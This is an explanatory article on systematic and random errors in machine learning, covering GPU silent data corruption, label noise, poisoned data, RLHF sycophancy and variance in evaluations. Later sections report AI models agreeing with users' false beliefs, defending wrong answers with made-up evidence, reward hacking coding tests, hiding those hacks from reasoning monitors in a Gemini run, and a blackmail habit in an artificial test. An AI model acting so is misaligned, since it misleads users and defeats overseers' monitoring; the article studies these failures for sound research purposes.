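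Some of the most harmful faults were hard to notice at first. They occurred in attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The model computes a "query" for the current word and a "key" for each word it might draw on, and compares them to set each word's weight. It then mixes the words' "values" in those proportions. Faults in the values caused large jumps in loss that faded as training continued. The loss rose only a little at first when the faults were in the queries and keys, but by the end these faults had raised it the most.

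The attention proportions always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A corrupted query can therefore make the model attend to the wrong words without producing an unusually large number, because the result is still a mixture of ordinary values. The optimiser then adjusts the weights as if those words were relevant. In the backward pass, by contrast, faults in most components did similar amounts of damage.

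The pattern in the forward pass held when the researchers changed the fault rate, the layer and the number of corrupted values, but they always scattered the errors at random. Real defects can produce more regular errors. In the simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, one stuck point in a matrix unit flipped the same bit in small square patches of the output, and a stuck point in fast memory corrupted an entire row. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), based on three million hours of simulation of a data-centre GPU, also describes flips of several bits at once and errors that cluster in groups of parallel calculations.

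### How often faults occur in large fleets

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. They detected 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. The true rate is probably a little higher, because the system checked only a sample of some calculations and other methods later found one more faulty GPU.

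All 18 incidents came from permanent faults, which caused repeated errors on the same GPUs at irregular intervals, from seconds to days apart. One faulty GPU ran the same small training job 50 times, and only one run went wrong.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives error rates for AI chips already known to be defective. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked training, or about one every 45 days. Defective general-purpose processors had a similar rate, which is much higher than the rate of errors caused by radiation. A test lasting a few hours could easily miss such a chip unless it put more stress on the chip than training does.

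Faults can also develop long after installation. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year in use. Some GPUs gave wrong answers only for certain operations or ranges of numbers. One multiplied matrices correctly except when the inputs fell within particular ranges.

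### Faults in models in use

A model in use has no later training steps to correct an error. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in GPU instructions while six small language models were running. One flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either result, eight flips would be expected to do so in 1 − 0.783⁸, or about 86%, of runs, so the flips seem to have acted almost independently. The researchers counted any change in the output as an error, including changes that a user might not mind.

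Most individual flips were harmless, but the effect depended greatly on which bit flipped. In two of the model families, flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number caused a silent error in almost a quarter of runs, up to 96 times as often as flipping a low-order bit. In one case, a flip changed 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. Bit flips chosen by an attacker do far more harm than the same number of random flips.

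A chance fault can also cause a lasting error. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes tests of an image-recognition chip under a proton beam. In one set of 100 images, the chip labelled the first 61 correctly and the remaining 39 "bird", although none of those 39 showed a bird. It kept working at normal speed and raised no alarm. The corruption must have been in something that the chip did not refresh between images, such as a stored setting. Running the same image again would probably have produced "bird" again.

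### Error-correcting codes and checksums

Error-correcting codes add extra bits to stored data so that the memory can detect and repair flipped bits. The usual codes correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that three or more flips can escape detection, and that these codes do not cover errors made during a calculation. The correction circuits also have to work, and Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory changed a single bit without triggering any correction.

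Engineers can check a matrix multiplication with a checksum. Suppose a GPU multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and then adds up each row of the result. It should get the same sums by adding up the rows of B first and multiplying A by those sums:

(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The second route takes much less work than repeating the whole multiplication.

A checksum can detect a fault only if the fault changes the sums by more than ordinary rounding does. Bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can hide an error. Ma and colleagues could not detect faults reliably with checksums and recommended repeating the calculation instead. Lei and colleagues improved the method by adding up the GPU's 32-bit intermediate results before the GPU rounded them to 16 bits. This let them detect errors about 10,000 times smaller.

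### Repeating a calculation

Altenbernd and colleagues propose repeating a training step only if it looks harmful. Their program tracks the typical size of the changes to the weights. If that size jumps much more than usual, especially when the gradient also jumps, the GPU repeats the step. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, with a fault about once every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, faults had raised the largest model's loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.26. Detection slowed training by about 1%. Without detection, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

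Xia and colleagues combine three defences:

- The GPU computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results, because errors there leave so little trace.
- For the rest of the forward pass, the program checks how much the numbers grow from one layer to the next and compares each GPU with the others. If one stands out, all the GPUs discard the step and repeat it.
- In the backward pass, the program multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ again before the update.

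The scaling works because of how exponents are stored. A gradient of 2⁻¹⁵ has a stored exponent of 112, or 01110000. Flipping its fourth-lowest bit from 0 to 1 would make the gradient 256 times too large. After scaling, the stored exponent is 127, or 01111111, so flipping the same bit makes the gradient 256 times too small, which does much less harm. The highest bit is still 0, however, and flipping it now gives an infinite or invalid number.

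These defences slowed training by 1.65% on a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and by 6.76% on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Xia and colleagues measured the results in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended within 0.18 of the perplexity without faults. With only 10 corrupted numbers per fault, perplexity rose by 4.0 and 5.4 without protection and not at all with it. Scaling alone limited the rise to 0.07 and 0.25, while the comparison between GPUs missed most of these small faults.

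Xia and colleagues also tested a version of Altenbernd and colleagues' method. It slowed training by 11% to 12% and left perplexity 1.1 to 3.2 higher than without faults. This suggests that looking for large updates misses some of the damage, although Xia and colleagues had designed a rival method and used a different kind of fault.

Repeating a step repairs it only if the fault does not return. Both groups switched off their artificial faults during the repeat, so neither tested a fault that recurs. If a bit is permanently stuck, the same chip may make the same mistake both times, in which case comparing the two results will not reveal it.

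Many permanent faults cause errors irregular enough that repeating a calculation exposes them. Training programs often repeat some calculations to save memory, and Lei and colleagues compared the two results on the same GPU. This revealed 12 of their 18 incidents, and all 18 came from permanent faults. The check would miss a GPU that repeated its errors exactly, which may be one reason the faults they found were so irregular.

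### Comparing machines

A second machine can reveal a stuck bit because it is unlikely to have the same defect. When something suspicious happens in training, Zheng and colleagues' system divides the cluster into two halves, starts both from the same saved state and gives them the same data. It compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results. If the fingerprints differ and it is unclear which half is wrong, a third group of machines repeats the work. The system has identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. In a comparison on confirmed cases, it detected all of them, whereas a standard hardware test detected 30%.

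Comparing results between machines can reveal a faulty one only if healthy machines produce exactly the same results. They often don't, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order of calculations and of messages between machines, which changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

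At least one group must also be free of faults. Zheng and colleagues consider identical faults in every group unlikely, since defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for faults caused by wear, but not for a design flaw in every chip of the same model, which could make all the groups produce the same wrong answer.

### Checkpoints and the removal of faulty devices

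A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages. Restoring a checkpoint repairs the damage if it was saved before the fault began. When the corruption is silent, engineers may not know whether it was. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU whose errors become visible in only 0.01% of steps could contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices.

A restart also helps only if the fault does not return. In one case at ByteDance, engineers ran a job ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in at least six of the runs, at different steps, because a defective GPU was still in the cluster. In such cases, engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug.

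Removing a device helps only if its fault is permanent and engineers have correctly identified the faulty device. Lei and colleagues recorded 13 incidents in the first half of their monitoring period and 5 in the second, as operators removed the faulty GPUs they had found. Counting each server's recent failures, a method Pattabiraman and colleagues describe, would have missed most of these GPUs because silent errors do not register as failures.

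A faulty device can pass diagnostic tests. The manufacturer's tests identified only two of eight machines that Lei and colleagues knew to be faulty. In another case, a GPU failed a memory test but passed every test after a restart. A month later it corrupted data again, and the memory test found the same fault.

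## Human errors in data, labels and training objectives

Even when the hardware works correctly, a model can be bad because people decide which examples to collect, what to record about each one, how annotators should label them and what the training program should reward. Mistakes in carrying out these decisions are usually random errors, while a wrong decision causes a systematic error.

| Error | Example | Remedy |
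|---|---|---|
| Annotators make occasional slips | Clicking the wrong button | Repeated labelling or more data |
| The labelling guideline is wrong | Counting motor scooters as bicycles | A revised guideline, and new labels for the examples it affected |
| The examples leave out some cases | No photographs taken at night | New sampling |
| Developers record the wrong quantity | The cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is | A better measure |
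| Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Higher scores for agreeing with the user | A corrected objective |

### Which cases developers collect

A gap in the training data, such as the missing examples of cyclists at night mentioned earlier, can cause no errors until an input exposes the model's weakness. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls such an input a triggering condition.

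More data from the same source helps if a kind of case is rare, but not if it is absent. Suppose a developer has 10,000 photographs of roads, 200 of them taken at night, and wants 2,000 night photographs. Collecting photographs in the same way would require another 90,000, but sending drivers out after dark would require only 1,800. If the cameras switch off at dusk, collecting more photographs from them would not add any night photographs.

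*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method from the chemical industry to find gaps that need to be filled. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a team of specialists goes through a process step by step and considers what would happen if there were none of something, less of it or only part of it. In a chemical plant, "less" might mean too little water, while in machine learning it means too little data.

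Qi and colleagues applied the method to an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera. They examined data collection, labelling and data preparation as separate steps, and listed labelling mistakes, missing data and incomplete data as causes of low accuracy, each with its own remedy. The method makes it harder to skip a step, but the specialists still have to know which conditions the robot will encounter.

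### What developers measure in place of the target

Developers often can't record the quantity they care about, so they record a stand-in, called a proxy. Petersen and colleagues cite an algorithm that computes health risk scores and helps to allocate care in the United States. Researchers found racial bias in it, in the everyday sense of unfair treatment. Such a score can go wrong if it predicts the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient is.

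Suppose patients in two groups are equally ill and each need $10,000 of care a year, but those in one group have trouble getting appointments and receive only $7,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will score that group 30% lower than the other. A hospital that offers extra help to patients with predicted costs above $8,000 will then offer that group none.

A larger data set would make the predictions of cost more precise but would not change the $3,000 gap. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because it would also check the predictions against costs. The developers would have to choose a measure closer to illness, such as the number of chronic conditions in a patient's records. That measure would still understate illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, because more of their conditions are undiagnosed.

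### Why random label noise is often tolerable

Label noise means wrong answers in a model's training data. If the wrong answers are random, the model can often learn the right rule anyway.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Among lesions that look alike, a share p are cancerous, so the best guess is "cancerous" if p is above one half. Now suppose that each label flips to the wrong answer with probability η (the Greek letter eta). A lesion gets the label "cancerous" either because it is cancerous and its label did not flip, or because it is harmless and its label did:

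share labelled cancerous = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = (1 − 2η)p + η

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

share labelled cancerous − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

If η is below one half, then 1 − 2η is positive, and the share labelled cancerous is on the same side of one half as the true share. For example, with p = 0.7 and η = 0.2, the share labelled cancerous is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.62, so the best guess is still "cancerous". The argument applies to each kind of lesion separately, so it holds even if the noise is worse for some kinds than for others.

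The argument fails if the errors go mostly in one direction. Suppose that annotators label 40% of one group's cancerous lesions as harmless, perhaps because their guideline describes only how cancer looks on pale skin, and make no other mistakes. The share labelled cancerous is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the best guess changes from cancerous to harmless. These mistakes make 28% of the labels wrong. If 28% had been flipped at random instead, the share would have been 0.59 and the best guess would have stayed correct.

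The reversal affects every kind of lesion in that group with a true share between 0.5 and about 0.83, since 0.83 × 0.6 is about 0.5. Developers who knew the rate of missed cancers could correct for it by dividing 0.42 by 0.6 to recover 0.7. But they cannot learn this rate from the labels, so they would need a more reliable source, such as biopsies, for at least a sample of the lesions.

### Limits of the result

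The derivation assumes unlimited data. Random noise moves the share closer to one half, so it takes more examples to tell whether the share is above or below one half. For a true share of 0.7, the table shows how many similar lesions are needed for the distance from one half to be twice the standard deviation of the observed share.

| Labels that flip | Share labelled cancerous | Lesions necessary |
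|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | About 21 |
| 20% | 0.62 | About 65 |
| 40% | 0.54 | About 620 |
| 50% | 0.50 | No number is enough |

More data can therefore make up for random noise, but the price rises steeply as the noise approaches 50%.

The result also applies only to yes-or-no decisions with a threshold of one half. A hospital might want to examine every lesion with more than a 10% chance of being cancerous. If 20% of labels are flipped, a lesion with a true chance of 2% appears to have a chance of 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2, or about 21%. Every lesion would appear to exceed the 10% threshold, because the lowest possible apparent chance is 20%.

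Real models do not simply count the labels of similar cases. Consistent with the derivation, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that neural networks can often tolerate many random label errors with only a moderate loss of performance, whereas systematic errors push the model in a direction that ordinary training does not correct. However, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* that a very flexible model can fit arbitrary labels exactly, so it may memorise a wrong label instead of averaging it away, and make mistakes on similar cases too.

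When labels are numbers, the size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. Manoj and colleagues used a squared loss on the base-10 logarithms of the values. With the usual scatter between laboratories in their simulated data, a single value a thousand times too large added about as much to the loss as 5,000 correct values.

### Repeated labelling and shared guidelines

Developers can reduce random label errors by asking several annotators to label each item and taking the majority answer. If three annotators each get 10% of items wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

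3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three annotators each make independent slips on 10% of items, taking the majority label reduces the error rate to 2.8%, at three times the annotation cost. But if they make no slips and follow a guideline that is wrong for 10% of items, all three give the same wrong answers and the error rate stays at 10%.

Agreement between annotators is therefore a poor guide to whether their labels are correct. The three independent annotators all agree on only 73% of items, while the three with the wrong guideline agree on every item. A manager who chose the team that agreed more often would get more than three times as many errors in the majority labels.

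Most real projects have both flawed labeling guidelines and random annotator mistakes. Suppose the guideline is wrong for 5% of items and each annotator also slips at random on 5%. A single annotator gets about 9.5% of items wrong, and a majority of three gets about 5.7% wrong. Even a thousand annotators could not get below 5%. To reduce the error further, the developers would have to compare a sample of the labels with trusted answers, find the pattern in the mistakes and rewrite the guideline. Annotators would then have to recheck the examples that the old guideline affected.

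### Values copied from scientific papers

Scientists who train models on published measurements face the same limit of majority voting. Manoj and colleagues collected data on how much a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. No database of these measurements existed, so they used a language model to extract them from papers.

Some errors affected one value at a time. An earlier version of the data listed a coefficient of 110 for one material, although the paper reported 15.5. The program had taken the 110 from a description of the direction in which the researchers cut the crystal.

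Comparing independent reports of the same quantity can expose such a mistake. Suppose five papers give 14, 15, 15, 16 and 150. The mean is 42, but the median, the middle value in order of size, is 15. A program can flag 150 because it is far from the median.

This no longer works once most of the reports contain the same error. If one paper misplaces a decimal point and two others copy its value, the five reports might be 15, 16, 150, 150 and 150. The median is now 150, and the program would flag the two correct values. The same thing happens if the extraction program misreads a unit in the same way in every paper. Manoj and colleagues conclude that no purely statistical method can tell a systematic error in the majority from the truth. They recommend two other sources of evidence:

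- **Provenance**, a record of where each value came from. It can show that three reports go back to one measurement and should count only once. The researchers' checks held or rejected 86 values because the papers had quoted them from elsewhere or given them for comparison.
- **Physical constraints.** The symmetry of a crystal rules out some coefficients altogether, and physical laws link others. One extracted coefficient was 10.73, although two other values from the same paper implied 103. A gap of close to ten times pointed to a mistake with units.

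Checking a value against a physical law can reveal an error even when only one paper has reported the value or many sources have copied it. The check cannot detect an error smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

In the latest run, the program extracted 816 values from 43 papers, and the checks rejected 402 of them. The researchers then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a hand-prepared version and found that 30 were defective. Simple checks that did not use the hand-prepared version caught 21 of these, mainly by applying symmetry rules to every class of crystal instead of just one. The three papers were old and full of dense tables, so the share of defective values in a typical modern paper is probably lower.

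Manoj and colleagues also created an artificial dataset in which 15% of the records were wrong and they knew which ones. Comparing reports of the same material by voting found 58% of the errors. Combining voting with physical checks and a model that looked for implausible values found 81%, and 85% of the records that the combined method flagged were wrong. These percentages depend on how the researchers designed the data. Voting needs at least three reports of a material, and just over half of the artificial materials had only one, which limited how many errors it could find.

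Models trained on the uncleaned data had an average error 32% larger than models trained on correct data. Cleaning reduced the difference to about 3%. A loss function that gives less weight to large gaps between predicted and recorded values recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. When the data had no errors, cleaning made the model slightly worse because it removed some unusual but correct values.

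The errors did the most damage when the aim was to find the best material. In the artificial data, 89% of the 20 largest values were wrong before cleaning and 1% after it. Random errors raise some values and lower others, but a search for the largest value picks out the raised ones, which can turn random errors into a systematic overestimate.

In the real data, the researchers found that records with the same recorded conditions but different values were a larger obstacle than wrong numbers. Between 39% and 72% of the accepted records conflicted with another in this way, depending on which conditions the researchers compared. Both values might be correct if the crystals differed in a condition that nobody had recorded. A model cannot distinguish these differences from random noise, and neither cleaning the data nor using a more powerful model can explain them. The remedy is to add the missing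 conditions from the original papers, where the papers give them.

### Deliberately planted data

People sometimes plant wrong data to change what a model learns. These errors are systematic because the planted examples all push the model in the same direction.

The calculation for label noise suggests that the harm from planted examples depends on their share of the relevant examples, not of the whole data set. Suppose someone publishes 200 web pages with a false claim about a small village, and only 50 accurate pages about the village exist. Then 80% of the pages about the village are false. Doubling the data set with pages on other subjects would halve the planted pages' share of the whole, but 80% of the pages about the village would still be false. On a subject with a million accurate pages, 200 false ones would make up only 0.02%.

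A fixed number of planted examples about an obscure subject could do similar harm in data sets of very different sizes, but their share of the data matters more when there is plenty of accurate data on the subject. This is only a rough guide, because a claim may have to appear many times before a model learns it, and the model may apply what it learns about one subject to another.

The planted pages about the village outnumber the accurate ones, so a majority vote among the pages would confirm the false claim. More data would help only if it included accurate pages about the village. Qi and colleagues recommend a detector based on provenance, which might reveal that all 200 pages came from one source within a week.

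### Systematic errors in human preference ratings

Many language models learn partly from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

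Raters' choices contain systematic errors. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, reviews evidence that raters and reward models favour longer answers, lists, bold text and emojis, and that length accounts for much of the measured benefit of training on preferences. Raters also tend to prefer answers that match the user's opinions, which encourages models to agree with users even when the users are wrong (sycophancy). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which training on ratings taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing made-up or selective evidence. Raters' approval rose, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

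Even a small tilt in the ratings can have a large effect. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

score of A − score of B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. If the raters are evenly split, the difference in scores is zero. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of P shifting from 0.50 to 0.53, which makes the difference ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12.

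Developers then train the language model to seek high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training. In the simplest case, where all answers that agree with the user's false belief get one score and all answers that correct it get another, their formula becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × difference in scores)

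where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and the difference is 0.12 in favour of agreeing.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 45% |

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because the effect remains even when Shapira and colleagues assume an unlimited number of ratings. Random misclicks by raters, by contrast, bring P closer to one half, which weakens the reward but does not change which answer scores higher.

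To see how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a false belief, such as a wrong answer that the user thinks might be right. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

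They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Optimisation made the answers more truthful where the reward was right, so the fault was in the reward.

### Better guidelines, different raters or a corrected reward

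Some of these errors come from how developers set up the rating task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how raters interpret terms such as "helpful" and "harmless" differently, judge by superficial features under time pressure, and cannot express uncertainty when forced to choose. It recommends either separate ratings for each quality or clear instructions on priorities, such as putting accuracy before fluency, along with an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty. If raters often choose "unsure" for an item, the item or the criteria may be unclear.

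The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking or expert labels where raters might choose a fluent but wrong answer. It also warns that some tasks have no single correct preference, because one user wants detail that another finds tedious. Averaging over many raters then gives a precise estimate of the average preference, which may suit neither user.

Hiring more raters reduces an error only to the extent that the raters err independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that raters who share working conditions and have seen similar material may all lean the same way. Shapira and colleagues suspect a similar problem when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They expect that having someone else rate the answers would reduce sycophancy, but have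 not tested this.

Developers can also correct the reward directly by penalising agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example above, it is 0.12, which cancels the difference in scores and keeps the rate at 20%. They did not test this correction, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty worked. The penalty requires a program that recognises agreement, and a model under strong training pressure may learn to agree in ways that the program misses.

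*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a reward based on explicit criteria, one of which penalised sycophancy. Models rated the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. With a larger penalty, the two ratings were much closer together. This held for all three models tested and for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

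Removing one systematic error can introduce another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that reduced reward models' preference for long answers but made the models worse at predicting human preferences overall. Both methods also more than doubled the models' failures on questions where raters favoured the longer answer. Length is partly a sign of a complete answer, and the corrections seem to have removed some of this useful information along with some of the bias.

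### A penalty in the wrong place

A training objective can be wrong even if every label is right. In programming tasks, the reward may depend on whether the model's code passes a set of automatic tests. If the model can pass them without solving the problem, training will reinforce that shortcut. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Shapira and colleagues regard errors in this kind of reward as failures of specification, because a correct test would distinguish good answers from bad ones.

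Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report:

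| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the answers associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that the problem was going away. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

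In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not be typical of larger runs.

Longer training with the same objective would probably have strengthened the habit, and repeating the run would again have rewarded the model for not mentioning its shortcuts. The remedy is to stop penalising the reasoning. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The shortcuts need a separate correction, such as tests that a model can pass only by solving the problem.

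### Tracing a learned habit to its cause

In Google's case, engineers could identify the misplaced penalty, but it is often much harder to find which part of training caused a habit. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model, the teacher. They found that if the trained model picks up a bad habit, deleting the examples that display it, the obvious remedy, often works surprisingly poorly.

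The researchers examined three habits of a Gemini model: expressing negative emotions, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly artificial test. The model had picked up the last two largely from its teacher. For both, deleting certain small sets of questions from the training data did not remove the habit, but having a different teacher answer those questions did.

This suggests that the new answers counteracted something the model was still learning from the rest of the data. Engels and Nanda do not yet know which examples, or which features of them, pass on the habits. Their results show that deleting visible errors may leave the cause in place, so developers should retest a model after cleaning its data.

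Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for calculating how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help developers decide which part of an objective to change.

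## Measuring both kinds of error in a trained model

After correcting a data set or training objective, developers test the new model to see whether it has improved. A higher score may mean that the cause of an error is gone, or it may be due to chance. To tell which, they need to know how much the score varies when they repeat the test without changing anything, and which mistakes recur every time.

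### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each take a benchmark (a standard test) with 100 questions. Model A always fails the same 20 questions. Model B fails each question one time in five, at random. If Model B gets its average score in a single run, both models answer 80 questions correctly, and the results don't show which model's errors are random.

A second run does. Model A fails the same 20 questions again. Model B fails about 20 too, but only about four of them are questions it failed the first time. After five runs the difference is plain:

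| Questions answered | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly in all five runs | 80 | About 33 |
| Correctly in some runs only | 0 | About 67 |
| Wrongly in all five runs | 20 | About 0 |

Model A's developers should look for what its 20 questions have in common. Model B's developers would waste their time doing so.

Real systems fall between Model A and Model B. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents (programs in which a language model uses tools over many steps) ten times each on 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. Given five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. An agent like Model B, with the same chance of success on every problem, would solve about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. For an agent like Model A, both figures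 would be 34.4%.

On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.10 in all three runs, while a second model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. But three runs are too few to show that the first model always fails. A model that fails 60% of the time would fail three runs in a row about 22% of the time.

### What to repeat

Each source of random variation needs its own kind of repetition:

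| Source of variation | What to repeat | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the weights | Training, with new starting values | The data and their order |
| Order of the training data | Training, with the examples shuffled differently | The data and the starting values |
| Sampling of answers | The same questions, with new random numbers | The model and the questions |
| Order of floating-point operations | The same questions, under different server loads and on different chips | The model, the questions and the random numbers |
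| Choice of test questions | The test, with new questions of the same kind | The model |

Programs generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the effect of a model's initial weights by training several models with different seeds and taking the standard deviation of their final scores. It measures the effect of data order the same way, but notes that training repeatedly is too expensive for large models. Many researchers save money by changing one seed that controls both the initial weights and the data order.

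### How much results vary between training runs

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training method. The largest of those effects was 6.3 points, and detecting even that would have taken about 11 training runs of each version. But three runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary between seeds, and the one low score may reflect an occasional breakdown rather than ordinary variation.

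An ordinary test can miss this variation. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser on audiobooks six times, with a different random seed each time. On new recordings from the same audiobook collection, the share of words that the six models got wrong differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points. Choosing the model with the best audiobook score would have meant choosing the one that did worst on Common Voice.

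### How much one system varies between runs

Most chatbots' scores vary little between runs on a large test. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, ran each benchmark three times with different seeds, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The standard deviation was largest, at up to 4.2 points, on a benchmark with only 100 questions.

Agents tend to vary more, because an early difference can change the steps that follow. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though each run covered 500 problems. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

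In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each run by how often the resulting program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

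### Different answers to identical requests

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running the model normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should give identical answers.

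Even at temperature 0, a language model often gives different responses to identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model received 1,000 identical requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

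The cause is the same rounding that makes healthy GPUs get different results when they add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and after adding the second 4 it still has 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Servers process requests from several users together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions, so the answer one user gets can depend on how many other people are using the server.

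As with a race condition, the variation only looks random. It depends on the server's load, which users can neither see nor control, and the same group of requests on the same server would give the same answers. When the researchers fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. Fixing the order slows the server, by about 34% on average according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

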